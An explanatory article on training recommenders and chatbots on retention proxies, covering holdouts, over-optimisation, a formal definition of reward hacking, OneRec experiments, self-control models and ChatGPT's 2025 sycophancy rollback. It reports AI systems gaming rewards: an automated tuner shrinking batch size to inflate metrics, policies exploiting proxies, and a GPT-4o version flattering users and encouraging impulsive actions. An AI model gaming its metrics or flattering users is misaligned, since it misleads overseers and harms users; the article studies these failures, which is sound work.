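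Finally, the company should have set up the holdout before launch and made it large enough to be useful. If retention is 50 per cent and nearly everyone else is on the new policy, detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points takes about 2 million users in the holdout. A service that held back 1 per cent of its users would therefore need about 200 million in total, though a smaller one could still rule out large losses. The company should also decide in advance how long the holdout will last and what result would make it restore the old reward, because few teams will want to restore it after a year of good engagement figures.

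## How optimisation weakens the link between proxy and retention

A holdout measures the policy that a company launched, but the company usually keeps training after launch. Engineers switch to a larger model, let it search more of the catalogue, or refit the reward on newer data, and each step can raise the proxy further. Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so far that it keeps rising while retention stalls or falls. This can happen even with a reward that passed all its tests, because a link between proxy and retention that holds under one policy may not hold under the next.

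### The highest scores contain the largest errors

Suppose a title's proxy score $P$ is its true value for retention, $V$, plus an independent error $\varepsilon$, with everything measured from the average. If the value and the error both follow bell curves, a title that scores $p$ above average is worth, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid P=p]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,p .$$

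If the error has the same variance as the value, the title is worth $p/2$. For unfamiliar titles, which have had few responses, the error variance might be nine times the variance of the value, and then the title is worth only $p/10$.

The proxy's errors average zero over the whole catalogue, but a policy that picks high-scoring titles will mostly select ones with positive errors. Suppose a catalogue has 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar titles, and true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The errors are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar titles and 3 for unfamiliar ones. The best-scoring familiar title will score about 4.3 and have a true value of about 2.15, while the best-scoring unfamiliar title will score about 9.6 and have a true value of about 0.96. The policy will therefore show the unfamiliar title and get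 less than half the value of the familiar one. A larger catalogue would increase the loss.

An engineer can correct for this by shrinking the scores before comparing them, halving those of familiar titles and dividing those of new titles by ten. New titles then rarely score highest, so the system has to reserve some recommendations to learn about them. The correction also handles only errors the engineer can measure, such as noise from small samples.

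The warning sign is that whatever the system selected does worse on fresh data. *Weight Coding* (2026) reports an example in model selection. Agents built on language models edited the weights of a Pin recommender and kept the edits that improved recall@10, the share of relevant items that the model places in its top ten, on one day's data. On later days the gain was 4.5 points smaller on average, though still positive. The paper acknowledges that the days could share biases, and fresh data of the same kind would not reveal them.

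### Beyond the range of the logs

A weight fitted to logs reflects the effect of behaviour in the amounts that occur in those logs. Suppose few people in the logs watch more than four episodes in an evening, and each episode up to the fourth raises the chance of renewing by 2 percentage points. Each further episode lowers it by 1 point, because people finish the series and have nothing left to watch. The fitted weight will be about 2 points per episode. A policy that gets someone to watch eight episodes then gets a reward of 16 points, although the true effect is 4. At twelve episodes, the reward is 24 and the true effect is zero.

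Weights learned from experiments have the same limitation, because archives of long tests contain few large effects.

A team can detect this before retention data arrives by tracking how much of the reward comes from amounts of behaviour that were rare in the logs. If that share grows, the team can cap how much of the behaviour counts towards the reward, for example at four episodes. Somebody has to choose the cap, and above it the policy can no longer distinguish a series that people like from one they love.

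Kuaishou uses a tighter limit in its generative recommender, OneRec. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that compares how long someone watched a video with how long they watched earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of each training batch get +1, videos the user marked as disliked get −1, and all others get 0. So the policy can't get a higher reward by showing longer videos, or by finding a few people who will watch for hours.

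### Raising the behaviour without its usual cause

Sigerson and colleagues use the hypothetical example of a notification sent every seven days to illustrate how a team might game a metric.

Suppose 30 per cent of users open an app on day 7. Of these, 80 per cent are active on day 60, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, so 38 per cent of all users are active on day 60. Reminders then raise the day-7 share to 50 per cent. If the old relationship held, day-60 activity would also rise to 50 per cent. But the extra visitors opened the app because of the reminder and still have a 20 per cent chance of being active on day 60, so the total stays at 38 per cent.

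Among people active on day 7, the share still active on day 60 falls from 80 to 56 per cent. This is a clear warning sign, but it takes two months to appear. Unusually short additional visits would be an earlier sign. The team could leave prompted visits out of the proxy, but this would also exclude visits from reminders that people found useful and visits they would have made anyway.

*RecEvolve* (2026) reports that an automated tuning system found a shortcut of this kind during development. The recommender learned by picking the right item from all the items in a training batch. The system cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000, which left fewer wrong items to choose from, so the proxy metrics rose although the model was no better. People noticed and reversed the change.

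A policy can also improve only the part of its output that the reward covers. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the first version of Kuaishou's system, in which a neural network generates codes for the videos to show. After reinforcement learning, more than half of the codes matched no real video, so the team added a reward for valid ones. When the reward covered only the five most probable of 128 outputs, those five quickly became 100 per cent valid, while validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When it covered five chosen at random, overall validity climbed to 95 per cent. Random checks are easy here because a program can tell at once whether a code is valid, whereas checking whether a user was satisfied is much harder.

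### Creators respond to the reward

On services where people upload their own work, creators learn what the recommender promotes. If the proxy rewards each completion, a creator can cut a ten-minute video into ten parts and get up to ten completions from the same viewer. If a play counts after 30 seconds, a creator can delay the interesting part until just after that point.

An A/B test will usually miss the effect of creators adapting to a new policy. With 1 per cent of users on the policy, creators have little reason to change what they make, so they adapt only after the launch. A holdout can miss the effect too, because its users choose from the same catalogue as everyone else. If the catalogue gets worse, it gets worse for both groups, so the difference between them may not change.

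The first OneRec report describes a related problem with viral content farms, accounts that mainly repost and clip other videos and whose quality is uneven. Without extra filtering, the new recommender showed their videos much more often than the old system did. The policy's selections changed, and the report doesn't show that the farms changed their output, but more exposure would give them a reason to produce more. Kuaishou limited the farms' share of recommendations, and when the farms exceeded the limit, the system multiplied their reward by a number below 1. Their exposure fell by 9.59 per cent, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

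That remedy requires identifying the farms reliably, and they have a strong incentive to avoid detection. A team can look for signs of adaptation in the uploads, such as an unusual number of videos just long enough to qualify for a reward. It could also launch the new reward first in a few countries where creators mostly serve a local audience. Comparing a few countries is very noisy, though, and the launch would have to last long enough for creators to respond.

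### Refitting the reward on the policy's own data

Even when creators do not act strategically, what a behaviour indicates about a user changes over time. If a service introduces autoplay, users can finish an episode without deciding to continue, so a completion becomes weaker evidence of interest. Refitting the weights on a schedule can help, but the new retention data will come from the policy that the previous weights produced.

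Refitting the proxy on new logs can strengthen a mistake. In the invented service with 500 heavy and 500 light users, 90 per cent of heavy users and 50 per cent of light users stay, whether or not they finish a show. Because of confounding, the weight fitted to the logs for a finished show is 16.7 percentage points. The easiest way for a policy trained on that weight to get more finishes might be through heavy users. If the share of heavy users who finish a show rises from 60 to 80 per cent, while the share of light users stays at 20 per cent, the new logs show that 82 per cent of finishers stay, compared with 58 per cent of the others. The refitted weight is therefore 24 points. If the share of heavy users who finish then rises to 95 per cent, the next refit gives about 31 points, although the service has kept 700 subscribers throughout.

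A weight that grows at every refit while retention stays flat is therefore a warning sign. Comparing users on the new policy with the holdout, who remain on the old one, can help to find the cause. If the link between the behaviour and retention has changed in both groups, something outside the policy has probably changed, such as the product, the audience or the catalogue. If it has changed only among users on the new policy, over-optimisation is more likely.

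Refitting also corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. Suppose a good title has a 20 per cent completion rate, but only 4 of its first 50 viewers finish it. A result this low happens by chance about 2 per cent of the time. If the policy stops showing titles with estimated rates below 15 per cent, nobody else will see this one, and its estimate will stay at 8 per cent. A bad title with a lucky start will still be shown, so data from new viewers can correct its estimate. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) argues that recommenders can get stuck this way because they censor the data they need to learn. Its field experiment supports a mechanism in which a temporary campaign shows people different content, and the system learns from their responses to match content to users better after the campaign.

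Randomised exploration provides such evidence continuously. If one recommendation in 100 is random, and a random title gets 40 per cent less viewing, total viewing falls by about 0.4 per cent. That is a substantial loss for a company like Kuaishou, which counts a change of 0.1 per cent in time spent as significant. Choosing at random among the top 20 candidates reduces viewing less, but provides no evidence about titles further down the list. Randomisation helps with the weights only if the refit compares people by what the system happened to show them, because comparing them by what they finished would bring the confounding back.

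A policy can still benefit from learning from its own recommendations. In live tests of the second OneRec version, a policy trained only on responses to an older system's recommendations reduced comments on the main app by 5.0 per cent and video views by 0.9 per cent. When the team included responses to OneRec's own recommendations, with about the same amount of data, comments rose by 6.4 per cent and views by 0.7 per cent. Such responses correct a policy's mistakes about how people will react to its recommendations. The risk of a feedback loop lies mainly in the weights used to estimate retention from those responses.

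### A definition of reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this kind of failure. It starts from a base policy $\pi_0$, which for a recommender would be the policy that produced the logs. A proxy reward $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$ if their correlation is $r>0$ over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount.

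Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_0,R),$$

where $J(\pi,R)$ is the average discounted reward under policy $\pi$. By this definition a disappointing gain doesn't count. A policy that raised the proxy by 10 per cent and left retention unchanged would be over-optimised but not reward hacking.

In one example, a few self-driving cars influence the traffic on a motorway. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two are closely related under normal driving, but a policy trained on speed learns to block the slip road. Cars already on the motorway then go faster, while those on the slip road never reach their destinations. Human drivers almost never stop there indefinitely, so the correlation measured from their behaviour did not cover this case.

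Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations under the base policy. $\chi^2$, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. If $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_0$ are the frequencies with which the two policies reach each situation and action, then

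$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0}-1\right].$$

For example, suppose the base policy shows two halves of a catalogue equally often, and a new policy shows one half 75 per cent of the time. Then $\chi^2$ is 0.25. If the proxy rises by 0.4 standard deviations and $r$ is 0.8, the true reward must rise by at least $(0.4-0.6\times0.5)/0.8=0.125$ standard deviations. If $r$ is 0.3, the bound is about −0.26, so the true reward may have fallen.

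The bound suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for moving away:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. Developers of language models use a similar penalty when they train on a reward learned from human judgements, but they usually measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows more slowly. If a policy raises an item's share of recommendations from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, that item adds 0.99 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.046 to the KL divergence. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much better at stopping a policy from relying on items that the logs hardly cover.

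Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance between the situations that policies reach as well as between the actions they choose. This matters when small changes accumulate. In their blood-glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The two distances are the same in a contextual bandit, which treats each visit separately, but they can be very different for a system that plans over a user's whole history.

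The experiments covered five tasks. The first two were traffic and glucose, and the glucose proxy prioritised the cost of insulin. The third was a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out political consequences. In the fourth, a language model trained on a small reward model while a larger one supplied the true reward. The fifth was a simple grid world where a robot could water tomatoes or stand in a sprinkler that made them all look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence.

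| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not run |
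| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every task. The broader penalty prevented this, although in the pandemic task it achieved only about a ninth of the possible improvement. These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. An operator who needs a proxy couldn't measure the true reward well enough to choose the strength this way.

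In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) avoid that step by training the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of all rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy. They still had to choose $r$ by search, and say that no principled way of choosing it exists. They also found that policies trained by the original method sometimes reached situations that the base policy never did. That method estimates how far the policy has moved from the base policy with a neural network, which the original training schedule had left underfitted. A recommender that records the probability of showing each item could directly calculate how far its action choices differ from the base policy's.

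### Applying the bound to retention logs

A reward fitted to retention logs will often count as a correlated proxy. If the true reward is the chance that the user returns, active users will score high on both the proxy and the true reward, and the correlation $r$ could easily be 0.9. But most of that correlation comes from differences between users, which a recommender can't exploit because it doesn't choose who visits.

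Suppose 96 per cent of the proxy's variance is between users, and only 4 per cent is between titles shown to the same user. A bandit policy can exploit only the 4 per cent, so it can raise the proxy by at most $\sqrt{0.04}=0.2$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The bound is positive only if this gain exceeds $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which requires an $r$ above 0.98. Even a proxy with a correlation of 0.9, which would look excellent, would therefore not guarantee any gain in retention.

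An engineer could subtract each user's average from both rewards, which doesn't affect which policy is best in a bandit. The right correlation to use would then be the one between the two rewards across titles for the same user, but this is practically impossible to measure because it depends on how single recommendations affect retention. If the correlation were 0.3, the policy would have to achieve more than 95 per cent of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance from the base policy before the bound guaranteed any improvement.

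The bound also doesn't cover policies that show titles the base policy never showed. If the base policy always displays its top-ranked title, the bound doesn't cover any change to it, which is another reason to randomise a little.

For retention, the theorem is more useful as advice about what to penalise than as a guarantee of safety. Staying close to the logging policy reduces the risk from most of the mechanisms above, but it won't correct a weight that was already wrong in the logs. It also prevents the company from discovering that some rarely shown kind of title is very good. The company can move away from the logging policy in stages, using each new policy as the base for the next once a long test has confirmed its effect on retention, but each stage then takes months.

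### Evidence from deployed recommenders

There seems to be no published case of a deployed recommender losing users because its training kept increasing a reward learned from retention. This may be because few companies use such rewards, or because those that do have little reason to publish their failures. The available evidence is about related kinds of reward.

The clearest recent case is the first version of OneRec. In one set of experiments, the reward was the predicted probability that a user would watch the video. One policy learned from candidate videos generated by the pre-trained model. A second learned from candidates it generated itself, so it could move further from that model. The second policy's reward was 5.61 per cent higher than the first's and watch time was 0.79 per cent higher, but time in the app, which mattered more to the company, was only 0.04 per cent higher. The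 *OneRec Technical Report* attributes this to a poorly defined reward and calls it slight reward hacking.

Time in the app was still about 1.6 per cent higher than under Kuaishou's traditional system, so this was not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But under both policies, people viewed between 13 and 14 per cent fewer videos than under the traditional system. The team used this reward to test training methods, then switched to a reward that a neural network learned from several kinds of response. With the learned reward, reinforcement learning raised watch time, time in the app and the number of videos viewed by about 0.2 per cent each on the main app.

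The comparison also suggests a rule for when to stop optimising. A company could run several groups at once, each with a different amount of training or a different penalty for moving away from the original recommender, and stop where time in the app or the autosurrogate levels off, even if the proxy is still rising. Each additional group takes traffic from other tests. Retention responds too slowly to use for this, so the team would be relying on one short-term measure to judge when another is no longer reliable.

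The second OneRec report describes a test in which the new model handled every request for 1 per cent of users. Compared with the earlier version, it increased comments on the main app by 29 per cent and time in the app by 0.4 per cent, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7 per cent there and by 36.7 per cent on Kuaishou Lite. If creators stop uploading because their new videos get too few views, a policy like this could damage the service in the long term, even if its early results are good. The report treats the fall as a critical problem, but the test can't show whether it affects retention.

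### Which errors learning removes and adds

A hand-designed reward relies on guesses about how much each behaviour is worth relative to others. Kuaishou, for example, chose to count a like as one second of viewing. With enough suitable experiments, a company could replace such guesses with estimates. It could also discover that a weight should differ between groups of users. Pinterest discovered this only after its one-second penalty had begun to drive away less active users.

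But learning also introduces confounded weights, noise from small archives, and the risk that each refit will amplify the previous one's mistakes. Neither approach can account for something the service doesn't record, such as a loss of trust.

The OneRec team came close to testing the two approaches against each other. It compared a learned reward model, which predicts several responses and combines them, with the hand-designed reward based on watch time. Neither was fitted to retention. Relative to the first version of OneRec, the learned reward raised comments on the main app by 15.5 per cent and the hand-designed one by 0.9 per cent. Time in the app rose by 0.269 per cent with the learned reward and 0.299 per cent with the hand-designed one, a difference well below what Kuaishou counts as significant. The results mostly reflect what each reward measured, since the learned one included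 comments and the other didn't.

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* argues that using real user responses avoids reward hacking, because there is no reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. This is true of errors in predicting what users will do, but a policy can still get users to watch a lot without affecting whether they stay.

Errors in a learned reward are usually harder to see than errors in a hand-designed one. If a reward is a short sum of plays, completions and saves, an engineer can look for the easiest way to raise each term. Nobody can do this reliably for a neural network that scores whole histories. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of rewards learned from human judgements, makes the related point that a good fit to the data offers no guarantee once a policy optimises the reward. Correlation with retention in the logs is also a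 less independent check on a learned reward than on a hand-designed one, because an algorithm chose the learned reward for that correlation.

Scheduled refits make this worse because the weights can change without anyone deciding to change them. A company can limit the problem by learning only a few weights, recording them, and requiring a person to approve large changes. The method of Liu, Sun and Zheng may help with that review. If the reward is a weighted sum of known behaviours, the method calculates the worst weights consistent with the assumed correlation, which shows the engineer which behaviours the policy is most likely exploiting. Its advantage shrank in tests where the true reward depended on something missing from the sum.

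## When users return but are not better off

If a company avoids all of these errors and its reward measures exactly how much each recommendation raises the user's chance of coming back, a policy trained on that reward will keep more users. Whether those users are better off depends on why they return, and satisfaction is only one possible reason. Some people open an app out of habit, and others open it after deciding not to. Some would prefer another service, but their friends or favourite programmes are on this one. Some subscribers want to leave but find cancelling too much trouble.

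A recommender has little influence over the last two reasons, but they make retention less informative. Suppose a tedious cancellation process stops 60% of the subscribers who want to leave. If a new policy makes another 50 people want to leave, only 20 of them will, and the other 30 will count as retained. Habit and weak self-control are more dangerous in a reward based on retention because the recommender's choice of items affects both. If certain titles bring people back against their own better judgement, a policy trained on retention will learn to show those titles.

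### A user with two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this conflict mathematically. It represents each user as an impulsive self, called system 1, and a self that thinks ahead, called system 2, and it treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants.

The user sees a stream of items. With probability $p$, an item appeals to system 1, and the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. The researchers call $p$ the moreishness of the content.

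System 2 gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that it still wants more. Every item also takes time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. System 2 therefore wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v-W$ from each. After that, system 1 keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which cost $W$ each and provide no value. The expected number of items in a visit, $T$, and the expected benefit to system 2, $S$, are

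$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

With $\bar v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, the user watches five items and gains 5 when $p=0$. They watch six and gain 4 when $p=0.5$, nine and gain 1 when $p=0.8$, and ten and gain nothing when $p=5/6$. If the content becomes any more moreish, system 2 foresees a loss and the user stops visiting. A company that adjusted $p$ to get the longest visits would therefore choose $p=5/6$, where the user gains nothing.

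Longer visits can also benefit the user. If the company left $p$ at zero and found content that raised $q$ from 0.8 to 0.9, the user would again watch ten items instead of five, but the benefit would double to 10. The company can't distinguish the two cases by the length of visits.

Retention is a better proxy in this model, because system 2 begins a visit only if it expects to benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the number of users as well as the length of their visits. Suppose the value of the user's time, $W$, varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 2. The user then visits every day when $p$ is 0, on 78 per cent of days when $p$ is 0.5, and on 41 per cent when $p$ is 0.8. Content that is more moreish makes visits longer but less frequent, so a retention reward would avoid it.

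Users can visit more often while becoming worse off only if something starts the visits without system 2's agreement. Kleinberg and colleagues mention embedded media, where people come across a platform's content on another service without looking for it. Notifications and habits could have the same effect, though this extends the model beyond the paper.

Suppose $p$ is 0.5, $W$ is 1, and someone has a use for an app on ten days a month. Each visit is worth 4, for a total of 40. The company then sends notifications that make this person open the app on ten other days, when it has no value to system 2. On each of those days they watch two items on average and lose 2. Visits double from 10 to 20 a month, while the total benefit falls from 40 to 20. The user still has no reason to delete the app, because the total benefit is positive. A policy that also chooses notifications could learn to send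 ones like these. Pinterest already uses its deeper-session reward to rank notifications.

### How much use comes from weak self-control

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) provides the best-known experimental estimate. The 2020 experiment included roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, according to a later policy brief by Allcott and colleagues.

The experiment had two interventions. In one, researchers temporarily paid people to use social media less. Their use stayed below its old level after the payments ended, which suggests that using social media today makes people use it more later. In the other, people could set limits on their own future screen time. Having this option reduced their use substantially, which suggests that they had trouble with self-control, since someone with perfect self-control would have little reason to set limits.

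Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. On that estimate, someone who spends 100 minutes a day on social media would spend 69 without these problems.

The experiment also suggested that people pay little attention to how habits form and are partly unaware of their own lack of self-control. This weakens the case for retention in the two-minds model, which assumes that system 2 foresees how long system 1 will keep the user on the platform. In the example with $\bar v=2$ and $q=0.8$, suppose $p$ is 0.9 but the user believes it is 0.5. The user expects to gain 4 from each visit but loses 4, and may keep coming back for a long time before noticing.

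The 31 per cent figure depends on the economic model as well as the experiment, and it measures time rather than visits. Some of the extra time must come from people staying too long once they have opened the app, which a retention metric would not count. Social media may also differ from services where people choose a film and watch it to the end. Habits can also be good for people. Spotify's podcast policy rewards recommendations that lead to repeated listening, and many listeners are presumably glad to have found a show they like. But the days on which people listen don't show whether they are glad of the habit or wish they would stop.

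### What retention gets right

Retention is still a better goal than clicks, because people click before they know whether an item is any good but decide whether to come back after they have seen it. In a 2018 company note, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the note but disputes his description of this pattern as natural, because the ranking system influences what creators make. A reward for clicks and comments would favour these posts, while a retention reward would favour them only if the people who disliked them came back anyway.

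Long experiments at Facebook and YouTube also suggest that demoting low-quality content can reduce engagement at first but increase activity later. In such cases, a company that only wanted retention would still choose the better content. Retention is also practical to use because a company can observe it for every user without surveys.

### Rewarding what people say

The most direct alternative is to ask users what they thought. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues trained a recommender at Google partly on surveys in which users rated an item they had recently consumed from 1 to 5. (Google's research site lists an earlier version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, from 2021.) The researchers analysed more than two million answers and found that people who finished the same share of an item often gave very different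 ratings.

Only about 2 per cent of people responded, and the system had roughly one answer for every few thousand engagement signals. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the missing answers (imputation). The network estimates the probability that a user would rate an item 4 or 5, based on the user's history, the item, its creator and the time spent on it. Most people who answered gave high ratings, so the network could have learned to predict that every item was satisfying. To prevent this, the researchers gave low ratings three to five times as much weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to match the real distribution of answers.

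The reward multiplies the usual engagement reward $r_e$ by the predicted probability $u$, but only if $u$ is above a threshold:

$$r=\begin{cases} r_e\times u & \text{if } u>0.75,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose engagement earns one point per minute. One video holds a user for ten minutes and has a predicted probability of 0.7, while another holds them for four minutes and has a predicted probability of 0.9. Multiplying points by probability gives rewards of 7 and 3.6, so the policy would still prefer the first video. The threshold reduces the first reward to 0, so the policy would prefer the second. In live tests, multiplying without a threshold reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

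The researchers tested the version with the threshold against a policy trained only on engagement for more than a month. They changed only one of the programs that propose items, and a separate ranking model still decided what people saw. Satisfying engagement rose by 0.23 per cent and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93 per cent, both statistically significant. These figures also rely on predicted answers, although the predictions come from a different model. Among people who did respond, five-star ratings rose by 0.48 per cent and ratings of one or two stars fell by 1.89 per cent. Likes rose by 0.53 per cent and dislikes fell by 1.11 per cent. These changes are fairly good independent evidence because neither model of the reward used likes or dislikes.

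The main weakness is that the 2 per cent who respond may not resemble everyone else. Suppose half of all viewings satisfy people, and that 3 per cent of satisfied viewers respond but only 1 per cent of dissatisfied ones. The response rate is 2 per cent, and 75 per cent of the answers are positive. If this gap were the same for every item, it would do the ranking little harm. But if fans of one genre particularly like answering surveys, the reward will favour that genre. Matching the predictions to the answers received can't correct this, because the answers themselves are biased.

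A rating of one item is also weak evidence of whether the whole evening was well spent. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they wanted to spend and comparing it with how much they spent. In their model, if people wanted five items and watched nine, the extra four imply a moreishness of 0.8. They warn against simply minimising the difference, because someone who never visits has nothing to regret but also gets no benefit.

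Surveys interrupt users and so lose the company some goodwill, and usually only the company can see the answers. An outside researcher could survey a panel of users, but couldn't easily link their answers to what each person saw. Christakopoulou and colleagues don't report retention, so we can't tell from their test whether satisfied users stay.

### Letting outsiders check

*Better Feeds* is meant to make such checks possible. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which connects research with technology policy, published it in March 2025. One of its 16 listed contributors, Leif Sigerson, is also the lead author of the 2026 workshop report on long-term experiments, so the two publications are not fully independent.

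The report rejects chronological feeds as the main alternative to ranking by engagement. They reward people who post constantly, and they make no sense for a film service. It asks governments to require three other things of platforms:

- Platforms would publish the data and weights that their recommenders use, the metrics by which they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics by which they judge their product teams.
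- Users could choose between recommenders, at least one of them designed for long-term value. Minors would get such a recommender by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform knew too little about what benefits them.
- Platforms would continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and let an independent auditor examine them.

The holdouts would show whether a year of product changes had raised or lowered whatever the company measures. If it measures only retention, they wouldn't reveal a harmful habit, and the changes would look better as the habit strengthened over the year. The core guidance requires platforms to disclose their measure of long-term value but doesn't prescribe one. In a short summary for US policymakers, the Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that platforms need data other than engagement, such as surveys and stated preferences.

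Surveying the holdout would be practical for a large service. If 2 million people were in it and 2 per cent answered, the company would have 40,000 answers. If about three-quarters of those were positive, and the company had many more answers from everyone else, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 percentage points between the two groups in the share of satisfied users. Keeping the holdout has bigger drawbacks than surveying it, because engineers have to maintain an old version for a year and the people using it miss any improvements.

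Publishing the weights would be easy if the reward is a short weighted sum of plays, saves and completions. Creators would also learn exactly which behaviours to aim for. If the reward is a neural network, the public would learn almost nothing from a list of its parameters, and an auditor would have to test how it scores particular items.

When users choose a recommender, they are thinking about how they want to use the service, so in the two-minds model their choice probably reflects system 2 better than their next click does. But few people will change a setting hidden in a menu, so the default matters more. Moehring and colleagues therefore recommend that every user outside the United States get a recommender designed for long-term value by default.

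### Chatbots that people come back to

The same methods apply to chatbots, which generate replies instead of choosing items from a catalogue. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained a reward model on user behaviour in Chai Research's app, which offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Whenever a user sent a message, a language model wrote four possible replies, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted reward.

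People at Chai chose the behaviours to reward. One reward model predicted whether the user would write again, another whether they would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and a third whether they would do both. The researchers compared the chatbot using each reward model with the same chatbot without one, giving each version to a separate group of new users and measuring how many were still active on day 30.

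| Behaviour the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

The reward that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' warning about session length. The retention gains are far larger than any in the recommender tests, probably because the replies are the entire product and the original chatbot was weak. The paper is a company preprint with placeholders where some figures should be, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. Chai released the conversations and labels, so outsiders can check the reward model but not the retention test.

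Irvine and colleagues assume people come back because they find the replies engaging, and don't measure whether users benefited. On an app that offers artificial friends, someone might also come back because they are lonely, or because they have become attached to a character and find it hard to stop.

### How return rates helped choose a version of ChatGPT

OpenAI used return rates to compare finished versions of ChatGPT, so they served as a proxy metric rather than a proxy reward. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest account, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

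By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers had produced many candidates for an update to GPT-4o, the default model, and tested a handful on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH flattered users and was too eager to keep conversations going. The company released HH anyway on 25 April.

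Users complained at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The model behaved this way because OpenAI had given too much weight in training to replies that users liked, including those they marked with a thumbs up. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from deeplearning.ai, OpenAI said that this signal had weakened other rewards that used to limit flattery.

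The thumbs ratings produced the flattery, and the return rate did not reveal it. People might have tired of HH within a few months, in which case a longer test would have exposed the problem. Or they might have kept coming back, in which case even a perfect measure of retention would have favoured HH. OpenAI withdrew HH too soon for anyone to know which. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would help most if people would have tired of HH.

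There is some reason to worry that users who keep returning are not better off. OpenAI and researchers at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and people who are already unhappy may use a chatbot more. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They also described users who came back every day for many hours, whom a retention metric would count as successes.

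These harms are also too rare to noticeably affect an average. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if all of them stopped using ChatGPT, the number of users would fall by only 0.07 per cent, so the company has to look for such harms directly. After the HH episode, it sped up its work on tests for flattery, which its competitor Anthropic had had since 2022. A company can use such tests to reject a version that does well on retention, but only for harms it has thought to test for.

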